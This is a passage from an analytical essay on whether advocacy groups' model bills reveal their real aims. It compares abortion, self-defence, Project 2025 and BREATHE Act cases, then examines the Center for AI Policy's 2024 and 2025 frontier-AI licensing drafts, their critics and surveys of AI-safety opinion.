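By far the most successful section of the model made it a felony to recruit, harbour or transport a pregnant minor for an abortion while concealing it from her parents. Idaho enacted a version in April 2023, with a penalty of two to five years in prison. The original bill followed NRLC's model "almost verbatim", according to *Idaho poised to become the first state to restrict abortion-related travel*, a client note from the law firm Reed Smith. Stateline's *Helping a minor travel for an abortion* reported that Tennessee followed in 2024, while similar bills failed that year in Alabama, Mississippi and Oklahoma.

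| Part of NRLC's model | Where legislators took it up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on giving information, running websites and making referrals | South Carolina, 2022 | Did not pass |
| "Trafficking" of minors | Idaho, 2023 | Enacted; courts blocked the word "recruiting" |
| "Trafficking" of minors | Tennessee, 2024 | Enacted; a judge struck down the recruitment clause in 2025 |
| "Trafficking" of minors | Alabama, Mississippi and Oklahoma, 2024 | Did not pass |

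Stateline's *First State Law to Criminalize Abortion ‘Trafficking’ May Inspire Others* (2023) reported that Idaho's law allowed people to provide information on abortions. A federal appeals court let Idaho enforce most of the law but held that the word "recruiting" covered too much protected speech, according to KFF Health News' *Idaho Adults Who Harbor Or Transport Girls For Abortions Can Be Punished*. In July 2025 a federal judge struck down the equivalent clause in Tennessee's law, as Axios' *Federal judge blocks part of Tennessee's "abortion trafficking" law* (2025) reported. The judge, Julia Gibbons, found that it reached public advocacy and counselling, and the state appealed, according to the Free Speech Center. Opponents had mostly criticized the website clause, but the speech restriction that became law was the word "recruiting", in a different section.

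The laws in Idaho and Tennessee show what two legislatures would accept, so they are a poor guide to what NRLC wanted. Mary Ziegler, a legal historian, and Megan Kovacs, who sits on the board of an abortion fund, told Stateline that legislators had concentrated on minors because voters accept rules about children more readily than rules about adults. NRLC narrowed its draft's information clauses under criticism but kept them, which suggests that the draft roughly reflected what the group wanted.

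### ALEC's self-defence model

ALEC's self-defence model shows how a group can drop a policy without any change in the law. Florida's 2005 statute removed the duty to retreat before using deadly force in public. Marion Hammer, a lobbyist for the National Rifle Association, presented it to an ALEC task force that summer, and ALEC adopted it as a model, the Castle Doctrine Act. About two dozen states had similar laws by early 2012. ALEC said the model protected people who defend themselves, while opponents called such statutes "shoot first" laws.

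In February 2012 George Zimmerman shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed 17-year-old, in Florida. The police did not arrest him at first, citing the state's self-defence law. Campaigners then targeted ALEC's corporate members, and Coca-Cola, Kraft, McDonald's and others left. In April ALEC closed the task force responsible for the model and said it would concentrate on economic policy.

The withdrawal suggests that the self-defence law was never a settled goal for ALEC as an organisation. ALEC gave it up within two months once supporting it became expensive, and went on promoting its economic models. The NRA continued to campaign for such laws, so the withdrawal does not show that the model's other backers had changed their minds. No state repealed its version because ALEC had withdrawn the text, and more states, including Missouri and Ohio, passed laws of this kind in the following decade.

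Whether the backers meant what the text said depends on which backer the critic had in mind. The text fairly stated a lasting aim of the NRA, but most of the companies that paid ALEC's dues had probably never read it.

### Project 2025

Project 2025 was a policy blueprint rather than a bill, and the dispute was over whether it showed the aims of Donald Trump, who had not written it. In April 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and its allies published *Mandate for Leadership*, a book of about 900 pages with recommendations for most federal agencies. Heritage presented it as a plan for the next conservative president, while Democrats presented it as Trump's plan for a second term.

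In July 2024 Trump wrote that he knew "nothing about Project 2025" and had no idea who was behind it. He also called some of its ideas "absolutely ridiculous and abysmal". Later that month his campaign managers said they would welcome the project's demise.

Once elected, Trump gave senior posts to several of the book's contributors. Russell Vought, who wrote its chapter on the president's executive office, became budget director. Brendan Carr, who wrote the chapter on the Federal Communications Commission, became its chairman. In October 2025 Trump referred to Vought on social media as "he of PROJECT 2025 Fame".

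The Center for Progressive Reform and Governing for Impact, two groups that oppose the project, made the most systematic count of what followed. They listed 532 domestic actions across 20 agencies that the book recommends and that the executive branch could take without new legislation, then checked each against what the agencies had done. After Trump's first year back in office, they classed about half as begun or completed. Volunteers running a separate tracker, with its own list of objectives, found a similar share.

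This method counts an action in full as soon as an agency begins it, although courts or officials may still stop it. The list leaves out foreign policy and anything that needs Congress. A match also does not show that the book caused the action, because Republicans had wanted many of these policies for decades and Trump had campaigned on some of them.

Even so, the disavowals were a poor guide to what the administration would do, because a candidate has reason to distance himself from an unpopular document whether or not he agrees with it. Voters in 2024 had better evidence from Trump's first term. Heritage had published a similar book before that term began, and in 2018 it boasted that his administration had adopted 64 per cent of the recommendations within a year. Heritage had a motive to exaggerate, but it had made the claim publicly before the campaign began to deny any connection.

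A critic who treated every page of the book as Trump's plan would also have been wrong about many pages, at least after one year. For example, the book called on the Food and Drug Administration to reverse its approval of abortion drugs, but in the autumn of 2025 the agency approved another generic version of mifepristone, the main one.

### The BREATHE Act

A draft from the left had a different history. In July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the Movement for Black Lives, a coalition of Black-led groups, published its proposal for the BREATHE Act. The coalition wanted Congress to move federal money from policing and prisons to community services, and to plan the closure of federal prisons and immigration detention centres. Representatives Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib supported the proposal. Opponents cited it as proof that the left wanted to abolish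 the police and empty the prisons.

No member of Congress introduced the whole BREATHE Act. The coalition's response to other bills is more informative. In March 2021 it opposed the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, a milder bill that Democrats had passed in the House, because the bill sought to reform policing, while the coalition wanted to shrink it. In June 2021 Representative Cori Bush introduced the People's Response Act, which took up one idea from the BREATHE Act by proposing to fund unarmed emergency responses through the federal health department.

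If the coalition had only been bargaining, it would probably have welcomed the House bill, which contained a good part of what it had asked for. Instead it rejected the bill, which is fairly strong evidence that it had meant its own draft. Opponents were therefore right to read the draft as a statement of what the coalition wanted.

Their argument was weaker when they assumed that politicians who endorsed the proposal supported every clause. In a television interview in November 2021, the journalist Jonathan Swan pressed Tlaib on the plan to empty federal prisons within ten years. Tlaib would not say that she wanted to release everyone, and talked instead about the number of prisoners with mental illness. She may have been avoiding an awkward question, or she may have endorsed the proposal for its general direction. A politician can praise a long draft without accepting its least popular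 provision, though it is fair to ask her about it.

### The cases side by side

| Text | Stated purpose | Opponents' reading | Later conduct | Draft compared with backers' aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi's 15-week ban, from ADF's draft (2018) | Protect the fetus, women's health and medical ethics; to supporters, provoke a case against Roe | A step towards ending Roe | The state asked the Court to overturn Roe, then enforced a much stricter ban | Understated them |
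| Alabama's ban (2019) | Give the courts a clean test case | A near-total ban, even after rape | Legislators left out the exceptions after Roe fell | Went beyond the sponsor's stated preference; matched what the legislature kept |
| NRLC's model law (2022) | A roadmap for states after Roe | Censorship of information about abortion | NRLC narrowed the information clauses but kept them; two states enacted the section on minors | Roughly matched them |
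| ALEC's self-defence model (2005) | Protect people who defend themselves | A licence to shoot first | ALEC dropped it in 2012; the NRA did not | Matched the NRA's lasting aim, but not ALEC's |
| Project 2025 (2023) | A plan for the next conservative president | Trump's real plan | Agencies began or completed about half of the listed actions in a year | Overstated Trump's programme, though far less than his denials implied |
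| BREATHE Act (2020) | Move federal money from policing to communities | Abolish police and prisons | The coalition opposed a milder police reform bill | Matched the coalition's aims; less clear for its allies in Congress |

Opponents were at least partly right in all six cases, but these are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often opponents are right. Journalists and campaigners remember the Mississippi bill because it led the Court to overturn Roe. If the Court had refused to hear the case, few people outside the state would know who drafted the bill or cite it as an example of a modest text with a large plan behind it.

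Suppose, for illustration, that advocacy groups publish 1,000 drafts and that 50 of them conceal a much larger aim. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the concealing drafts become famous, because a hidden plan makes a good story, but only 2 per cent of the others do. That gives 20 famous drafts with a hidden aim and 19 without one. Someone who knew only the famous drafts would think that about half of all drafts conceal a larger aim, when only 5 per cent do. Other numbers would also lead to an overestimate, as long as drafts with a hidden aim become famous much more often than the rest.

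The six cases are also unusual because they include later conduct to examine. Many model bills never find a sponsor, so their authors never have to decide whether to accept half of what they asked for. Observers then have to rely on what the group says and on the other bills it supports.

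## What the Center for AI Policy's drafts said and what their authors wanted

RAAIA had no sponsor when CAIP announced it in April 2024, so no committee was bargaining with CAIP over which provisions to keep. But CAIP published a second draft a year later and told several audiences what the two drafts were for. That is more evidence than exists for most unsponsored bills, and it can be used to test the critics' first premise, that CAIP wanted what its draft contained.

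### What the 2024 draft would have done

RAAIA would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under an administrator whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. Mowshowitz notes that its senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier AI company in the previous three years. They also could not lobby for three years after leaving. The drafters evidently expected companies to court the agency's staff and wanted to make that harder.

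The draft sorted AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Systems in it | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low-concern | At first, those whose final training run used fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | None |
| Medium-concern | At first, those at or above 10<sup>24</sup> that met no higher tier's criteria | Register the training plan in advance, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80 per cent on any listed benchmark |
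| High-concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high-concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

The draft required permits only for systems in the high-concern tier, which depended on what a system could do. A developer whose system crossed the 10<sup>24</sup> line therefore did not yet need one. The draft exempted existing systems, but any company working near the frontier would have needed permits for its next model.

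For the top tier, the agency was to consider whether a developer had mathematical proof that its system was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably do what people intended. The agency would also consider whether the system was inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction, copy itself or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz thought no system powerful enough for this tier could pass with existing techniques, so he read the section as a ban for the time being. It probably would have worked as one, and nothing else in the draft's ordinary rules comes as close to a halt.

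#### Four permits

Under the draft, high-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights and deployment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Each permit would cover a particular set of chips, model or group of users, and a substantial change would require a new application. Three randomly chosen officials, known as "AI Judges", would decide within 60 days, with help from technical evaluators. A company that lost could go to an appeal board and then to the courts.

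The judges would score each application. For a training permit, they would consider whether the developer had a theory predicting how the model's capabilities would develop, a plan to stop if the predictions failed, and protection against the model escaping during training. They would also score the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Mowshowitz, who supported permits in principle, disliked the use of reputation because officials who distrusted a company could refuse it a permit even if it followed every published rule. His worry lends some support to Chilson's complaint in Reason that the agency could attach conditions to permits arbitrarily, although the courts would have been some check.

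Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have fared especially badly under the scoring. The draft required officials to weigh the benefits and risks of such models fairly and not to reject them automatically. By Mowshowitz's count, though, an open-weight model would fail five of the original eight considerations for deployment, because its developer can't trace users, withdraw the model or stop people from modifying it. He thought this was right. The scoring rules are better evidence of what the draft would have done than the instruction to be fair, and CAIP must have known that open-weight developers would struggle to meet them.

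#### Chips, lawsuits and prison terms

The agency would also have tracked high-performance AI chips. According to Chilson, anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the required form would have committed a crime.

The draft's civil liability provisions strongly favored plaintiffs. They combined a duty of care with strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence, but made an exception for genuine errors. Under joint and several liability, a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. Private citizens and the government could both sue, and courts could award punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment.

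The felonies, which carried 10 to 25 years, covered ignoring an emergency order, training a model after the agency had rejected the application, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, and lying in an application or about safety precautions. The misdemeanours, which carried six months to a year, included using or improving a frontier model without a permit, filing a knowingly misleading application, and sabotaging a model's benchmark scores to escape scrutiny.

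Mowshowitz, who accepted the felony terms, found it odd that a developer who never asked for a permit could face a lighter charge than one who was refused a permit and went ahead anyway. He also thought that sabotaging a benchmark should be a felony. Apparently nobody had worked through how the offences fitted together. The rulemaking section also refers to the emergency powers in "Section 11", but in Mowshowitz's numbering that section covers appeals and the emergency powers are in section 16. These apparent oversights are a reason for critics not to treat every detail as a considered choice.

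### Who could declare an emergency, and for how long

RAAIA's emergency powers included suspending permits, seizing model weights and keeping named people away from AI systems and hardware. The Federalist's hostile opinion piece *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) quotes the broadest power, to "issue a general moratorium on the use or development of frontier AI". Chilson adds that officials could seize and destroy hardware and have guards remove people from buildings.

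Accounts of the draft differ on who could start an emergency. Mowshowitz wrote that the president could declare one for up to a year, unless Congress extended it. The Federalist said the new agency could declare one. According to Chilson, seizing property required a presidential declaration, but the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without the president.

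In his letter to Reason, Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, disputed the six-month figure, writing that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval". Neither he nor Chilson quoted the clause, and Mowshowitz's commentary covers only the president's power, so it is unclear from the exchange how long the administrator's own order could last. Both men could be partly right if an order could run for six months but expired after two unless the president approved it. Chilson would then have had the right maximum, despite Green-Lowe's suggestion that he had inflated it, but the administrator could have acted alone for only two months.

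Even the shorter period supports a good part of Chilson's case. Green-Lowe disputed how long the emergency powers lasted but not that the administrator had them, and he defended them as "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies". By his account, CAIP wanted an appointed official to be able to use these powers against the industry for two months before needing the president's agreement.

Supporters had a serious argument for writing such powers down. Mowshowitz asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, and whether they would wait for Congress to pass a law. He disliked states of emergency, but thought it worse for a government to take emergency action anyway and call it something else. Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that officials with no agreed plan might hesitate too long or overreact, for example by nationalising all advanced AI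 in response to a marginal threat.

That is a good argument for a statute that lists specific powers and limits them. It fits RAAIA less well, because its list ended with a power to take any other action within the scheme of the Act that the administrator considered necessary against an imminent major security risk.

### Weather models, open source and Congress's veto

Chilson and Green-Lowe also disagreed about the draft's ordinary rules. Chilson wrote in Reason that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models, but it only let them use its short application form, which their developers would still have had to file. But Chilson made the rule sound much heavier than it was. The burden would have been light, and a weather model trained with fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations would initially have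 had no duties at all.

Green-Lowe was less convincing on open source. Chilson had written that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking false, but he replied only that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, which did not address tracking. The rubrics Mowshowitz lists gave credit for knowing customers' real identities and for a plan to trace a system's use. Chilson's version was too sweeping, because these were factors in a score and applied only to high-concern systems, but his concern had some basis.

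Chilson also claimed that the draft tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress veto an agency's rules. The text Mowshowitz quotes would have let the administrator skip the waiting period, normally 60 days, when delay would increase a major security risk, but it expressly preserved Congress's power to disapprove the rule. "Exempt" was therefore too strong, although the separate 20 per cent clause would have made a veto easier to get round.

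Chilson's claim about the courts was better supported. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring rule, a judge could not weaken the change without clear and convincing evidence that weakening it posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A company would have found the first very hard to prove, because it would have had to show that something dangerous would not happen.

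### The 2025 redesign

CAIP released its second draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA), on 29 April 2025. By then Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. In a funding appeal the following month, Green-Lowe called the new version "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on "bureaucracy and administrative law".

RAIA would require independent auditors to confirm that a frontier system had adequate safeguards against catastrophe before its developer could get a deployment permit. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand further safeguards, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). Green-Lowe wanted audits to be compulsory because outside evaluators had little bargaining power while companies hired them voluntarily, and companies could give them only a preview version of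 a model, or too little time.

| Provision | RAAIA (2024) | RAIA (2025), as CAIP described it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Registration and testing from 10<sup>24</sup> operations; permits for high-concern systems | Exempts narrow AI and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training |
| Who judges safety | Panels of officials | Private auditors, then a federal office |
| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment |
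| Hardware | Tracking of high-performance chips | Security and customer-identity rules for the largest data centres; reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter |
| Private lawsuits | Broad right to sue, with strict liability | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damages |
| Criminal penalties | Felonies and misdemeanours | Not mentioned |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties |

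CAIP kept a federal office that could block a dangerous system, along with hardware monitoring, new liability rules and emergency powers. It changed nearly everything about who was covered and who did the checking.

The entry threshold rose roughly 700-fold, if an AI chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Such a chip performs 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so reaching the old threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cost about $1.4 million, compared with the new threshold of $1 billion. The comparison exaggerates the retreat, because crossing the old threshold brought only registration and monthly tests. But it confirms that CAIP was not attached to the 2024 number.

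The change to the permits may have been a larger concession. If only deployment still required a permit, a company could train a system of any power before an official had to approve anything. CAIP had worried enough about models escaping during training to include protection against it in the 2024 scoring, so giving up control over training would have meant accepting a danger that the first draft had tried to prevent.

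It is less clear what happened to the prison terms. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists criminal liability among the key provisions of RAAIA, but CAIP left it out of the equivalent list for RAIA. The omission shows that CAIP had stopped advertising criminal penalties, but not that the drafters had removed them.

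Green-Lowe explained the redesign by its political appeal and did not say that CAIP had come to see government permits as excessive, so the change is weak evidence that CAIP's ideal policy had become milder. It is better evidence of CAIP's priorities, because when CAIP had to make the bill more attractive to a different Congress, it gave up administrative machinery and most private lawsuits before it gave up the federal veto over deployment.

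### What CAIP said the drafts were for

CAIP described its drafts differently to different people:

| When | Audience | What CAIP told them |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Congressional offices | They could use "part or all" of RAAIA |
| 2024, after Chilson's article | Readers of Reason | Congress should pass RAAIA swiftly |
| May 2025 | Potential donors | The proposals were "already as intense as we can make them" if Congress was to keep listening |
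| Mid-2025 | Visitors to its website | RAIA was "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity |

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented the draft as something that offices could take apart. CAIP posted it on 11 March, about a month before the official announcement drew attacks, so the offer cannot have been a retreat under criticism. CAIP also presented the draft as a contribution to a wider set of proposals, linking it to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI while noting that it did not agree with everything in the plan's 284 pages.

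The offer is consistent with urging Congress to pass the whole bill, since a group can want all of a law and still help an office that will take only a third of it. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy went further and wrote that it would work on compromise bills, or on a small portion of RAIA, and that it did not mind whether its name appeared on them. For offices that found RAIA unsuitable, it suggested three "bite-sized" policies from a separate action plan.

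Green-Lowe's statements about timing are harder to reconcile. In his letter to Reason, he wanted RAAIA passed "swiftly". A year later, he told donors that CAIP did not see its mission as passing the bill "this year or next year or at any particular time". He may have lowered his expectations after an unproductive Congress. He also had a reason to play down deadlines, since he was asking people to fund an organisation whose bill had not passed. Both statements are compatible with wanting the bill enacted as soon as Congress was willing.

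The funding appeal also described two common purposes of model bills. Green-Lowe called the draft a "proof of concept" that gave policymakers something concrete to discuss. He also wanted it ready for a crisis. In his view, Congress had been alarmed enough to act in the spring of 2023, after warnings from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but the AI safety movement wasted the opportunity because it had no concrete policy to offer. He expected the next opportunity to come from a mass movement or, more likely, a disaster, which he compared to the September 2001 attacks that led to the PATRIOT Act.

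#### The moratorium CAIP did not propose

Green-Lowe explained why CAIP did not campaign for a ban or pause on research into superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than compulsory audits if governments could enact and enforce it, but he saw nothing CAIP could do to bring one about. When CAIP's staff raised the idea with congressional aides, he wrote, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but when they proposed audits, they were invited back. He preferred some progress towards "a marginally helpful policy" to almost none towards the best one.

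Green-Lowe also wrote that RAIA's chip reports and data-centre rules would make it easier for the government to press a "pause button" if it ever decided to. Officials would know who owned the chips and would already have hired people to analyse the data. Nobody could have learned this from the text of the bill, where these rules are among the mildest provisions and look like modest record-keeping. He added that CAIP was not advocating a pause, only the capacity for one. A critic who had called the reporting rules groundwork for a possible moratorium would have been right.

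Green-Lowe's audience is a reason for some caution about his account. He was writing for effective altruists and others worried about AI, when CAIP was weeks from running out of money. Some of those readers favoured a pause, and he told them how the bill would help if one came. He may have made the draft sound more ambitious than he would have in a congressional office. But his account is probably close to what he believed, because he also told them that CAIP did not advocate a moratorium, which would have disappointed some of them, and he wrote in public, where opponents could quote him.

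### What kind of aim the drafts expressed

Neither draft was CAIP's ideal policy, if Green-Lowe's preferences are a fair guide to the group's. He thought a stronger policy would work better, and wrote that CAIP supported binding international agreements to limit the development of advanced or unsafe AI. He most resembles the cautious radical among the four hypothetical authors described earlier, except that he was open about wanting a stronger policy, at least by 2025.

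There is some evidence that the drafts were opening bids. CAIP had smaller policies ready for offices that wanted them, and the liability rules that Mowshowitz thought went too far in 2024 were much narrower a year later, as one would expect if CAIP had been willing to trade them. But Green-Lowe had to ask for less than he thought the danger called for, so the bill as a whole probably wasn't inflated for bargaining, though individual clauses may have been.

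CAIP presented RAIA as "something like the minimum set of policies", but it seems to have set that minimum partly by what it believed survival required and partly by what congressional staff would discuss. RAIA was weaker than RAAIA, so if RAIA was the minimum in 2025, either CAIP had asked for more than the minimum in the first draft or it had lowered its minimum to suit a Republican Congress. Green-Lowe also told donors that the policies could not guarantee safety or permanently prevent companies from deploying superintelligence. CAIP welcomed compromise bills too, but this is consistent with calling RAIA a minimum, because a group can support a law it considers inadequate as a step towards an adequate one.

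The critics' first premise therefore holds for the main provisions. CAIP wanted a federal veto over the most dangerous AI systems, closer tracking of the hardware and the power to stop development in an emergency. It asked Congress for all three in 2024 and kept them in 2025, though two drafts a year apart are only limited evidence of a settled goal. The premise is much weaker for the number of permits, the 10<sup>24</sup> threshold and the right of private citizens to sue, because CAIP changed them once the politics changed.

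The two drafts were "aspirational" only in the sense that neither was likely to pass soon. CAIP called RAIA "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in 2025, but CAIP intended legislators to use the text. By May 2025 its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, by Green-Lowe's count, and three offices had accepted its edits to their own bills. If "aspirational" describes an ideal that a group hopes to approach gradually, the word fits the moratorium that CAIP declined to campaign for better than it fits the bills.

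## Whether one group's draft can stand for a movement

CAIP wanted the main provisions of its draft. A critic who says the AI safety movement wanted them too has to connect a group of about ten people with everyone else who works on catastrophic risks from AI. Chilson pointed to CAIP's close ties to effective altruist funders. But ties like these connect almost everybody in a small field, so it matters which ties would make one group's draft representative of the movement.

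### Five tests

| Test | What would meet it | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The movement's members, or people they chose, approved the text | A movement with no governing body can never meet it |
| Endorsement | Other groups publicly backed the text | Groups that agree may stay silent |
| Funding | The movement's main donors paid for the work | Donors pay for an organisation, not for each clause |
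| Adoption | Other groups or legislators took up the text as their own | They may change it, or want it for different reasons |
| Shared views | Most members want what the text provides | Agreement on an aim can hide disagreement on the details |

A party platform meets the authority test because delegates vote on it. ALEC's models also meet it, though only as statements of ALEC's own position. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) reports that ALEC's public and private sector members voted in July 2025 to adopt a bill on AI taxes that the Alliance had drafted. That vote made the bill ALEC's, even though an outside group wrote it. Nobody can hold such a vote for the AI safety movement, so RAAIA fails the test. But any other text would fail too, even one that every AI safety group admired, so the authority test is too strict to settle the question by itself.

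Shared views differ from the other kinds of evidence. If a good survey found that most AI safety researchers wanted permits for frontier AI, a critic could rely on the survey alone, and RAAIA would add only an example of how permits might work.

### CAIP's donors and endorsers

According to Green-Lowe, CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and never had more than ten full-time employees. It needed about $1.6 million a year. Chilson wrote in Reason that "AI doomers" had hundreds of millions of dollars of effective altruist money behind them. If that is right, CAIP's annual budget was less than 1 per cent of the total, even if "hundreds of millions" meant only $200 million.

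Some of the movement's donors paid for CAIP's work, and in 2024 several of them gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. A commenter on Green-Lowe's funding appeal listed Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, among CAIP's funders. Green-Lowe also wrote that he had been an effective altruist for 15 years. So Chilson was right about the ties. But a donor who decides after half an hour is probably backing a team and a general aim, and is unlikely to have studied the scoring rules for training permits.

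By 2025 CAIP's income had fallen by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders he had approached without success, including Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, as well as the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the blogger Scott Alexander. By his account, none of them offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They told him that other opportunities looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, or that third parties had advised against CAIP. Commenters suggested other motives, such as fear of hostile press coverage and donors' own investments in AI companies. The refusals show that CAIP lacked the support of the movement's main institutions that year, but they are poor evidence of what those institutions thought about permits.

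There is little sign that other groups endorsed the draft, or that many sympathisers had read it. When Mowshowitz asked people on Twitter to read it, only Jules Robins took up the request. Robins said that passing something like it would be a "huge win", but worried that it relied on officials who embraced its spirit and might miss powerful models built for narrow tasks. Someone with legislative experience, whom Mowshowitz consulted privately, called the draft "a very good v1" but thought that creating a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review complained that CAIP seemed to think only America had real computers. Sympathisers criticised the draft both for going too far, as Mowshowitz did over its thresholds, and for not going far enough.

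The lack of formal endorsements for RAAIA is weaker evidence that other groups opposed it than it may seem. In 2024 CAIP was the only listed endorser of even the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a fairly uncontroversial bill to spend $5 million on standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

Green-Lowe called CAIP "one of very few organizations" able and willing to campaign openly for mandatory AI safety standards. He contrasted it with Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which he said had centred their work on more moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary federal standards and for a national computing resource for academics. He was asking for money and had reason to emphasise what made CAIP unusual, but his description is still hard to reconcile with the idea that RAAIA was the movement's agreed programme.

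But groups that are not "able and willing" to campaign openly may still want the same laws. American tax law limits how much lobbying most charities can do, while CAIP's tax status let it campaign for particular bills. Other groups may fear losing access to officials. One commenter on the funding appeal complained that AI safety lobbyists never say what they mean, in order to "get in the right rooms". If so, CAIP may have differed from other groups mainly in being open about what it wanted.

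### Licensing before CAIP's draft

Others proposed licensing frontier AI before CAIP did. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a case for regulation that included licensing. It proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators, and some means of making companies comply. Four of its 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and two listed Google DeepMind. Others worked at Microsoft, the Brookings Institution, a law firm and several universities.

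They treated licensing as the strictest of several ways to enforce the standards. A government could license deployment, as it does for new drugs. It could also license development, because someone might steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before selling them. They cited as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must register.

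CAIP's permits for training and deployment followed the same logic. The main difference was when each group thought such rules would be justified. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could be an excessive burden. Nine months later, CAIP proposed permits for any new system at or very near the frontier. CAIP had either dropped the earlier conditions or decided that they were now met.

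The paper's critics also judged a movement by one text. From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* attributed the paper to effective altruists and claimed that the authors "directly say they want regulatory capture", in which companies come to control their regulator. But Anderljung and colleagues warned against capture and suggested ways to prevent it, including a waiting period before former officials could work for the companies they had regulated. They also stated that the listed authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper is therefore uncertain evidence of its 24 authors' own views, and weaker evidence of a movement's views, since many of the authors may not have thought they belonged to it.

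Still, support for licensing in 2023 is good evidence that CAIP's central idea was not eccentric. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, also called for a licensing regime. Anderljung and colleagues cite American polls in which 52 per cent of respondents in January 2022 and 70 per cent in a later April survey supported government approval of certain AI systems before release. This support strengthens the critics' second premise by making it more likely that many people in the movement agreed with CAIP about permits. It also makes it harder to call permits extremist, since the head of the best-known AI company and majorities in both polls had supported something similar.

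MIRI sought a worldwide shutdown, which went well beyond RAAIA's proposal to let companies continue if they were licensed. A critic who treats RAAIA as the movement's position therefore understates what MIRI wanted and probably overstates what Americans for Responsible Innovation was asking for at the time.

### What surveys found

Surveys could show what people in the movement want, whatever their organisations say in public. But the recent ones are small, and their questions don't match CAIP's proposals closely.

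For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed about how to govern it. The researchers were not a sample of the AI safety movement, but their answers show that people can share CAIP's worry without supporting the remedy it proposes.

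The most relevant poll is from the same month. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Position | Share of 39 votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% |
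| Pause AI after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US lab | 5% |

(The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.)

In total, 60 per cent chose a ban or a pause of some kind, though for about a third of them the pause would depend on something happening first. If the 39 voters had been a random sample of effective altruists, the margin of error would have been

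1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 39) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points either way. The true share could then plausibly have been anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent. But they were not a random sample. They were forum users who chose to vote, and Denkenberger warned that the bias could be large.

None of the 21 positions was licensing, so a voter who wanted permits had to choose a similar option, such as "SB-1047 (liability, etc)" or making progress very slow through heavy regulation. The category for other regulation also seems to include companies' responsible scaling policies, which are usually voluntary, so it can't be used to count supporters of binding law.

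*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), a matching poll on LessWrong, let about 30 voters agree or disagree with each position separately. The most popular position was a pause now if every country joined. A pause by one country alone had almost no net support, and voters strongly opposed never building AGI. These voters wanted something stronger than CAIP's permits, but they wanted it internationally, which a federal bill could not have achieved.

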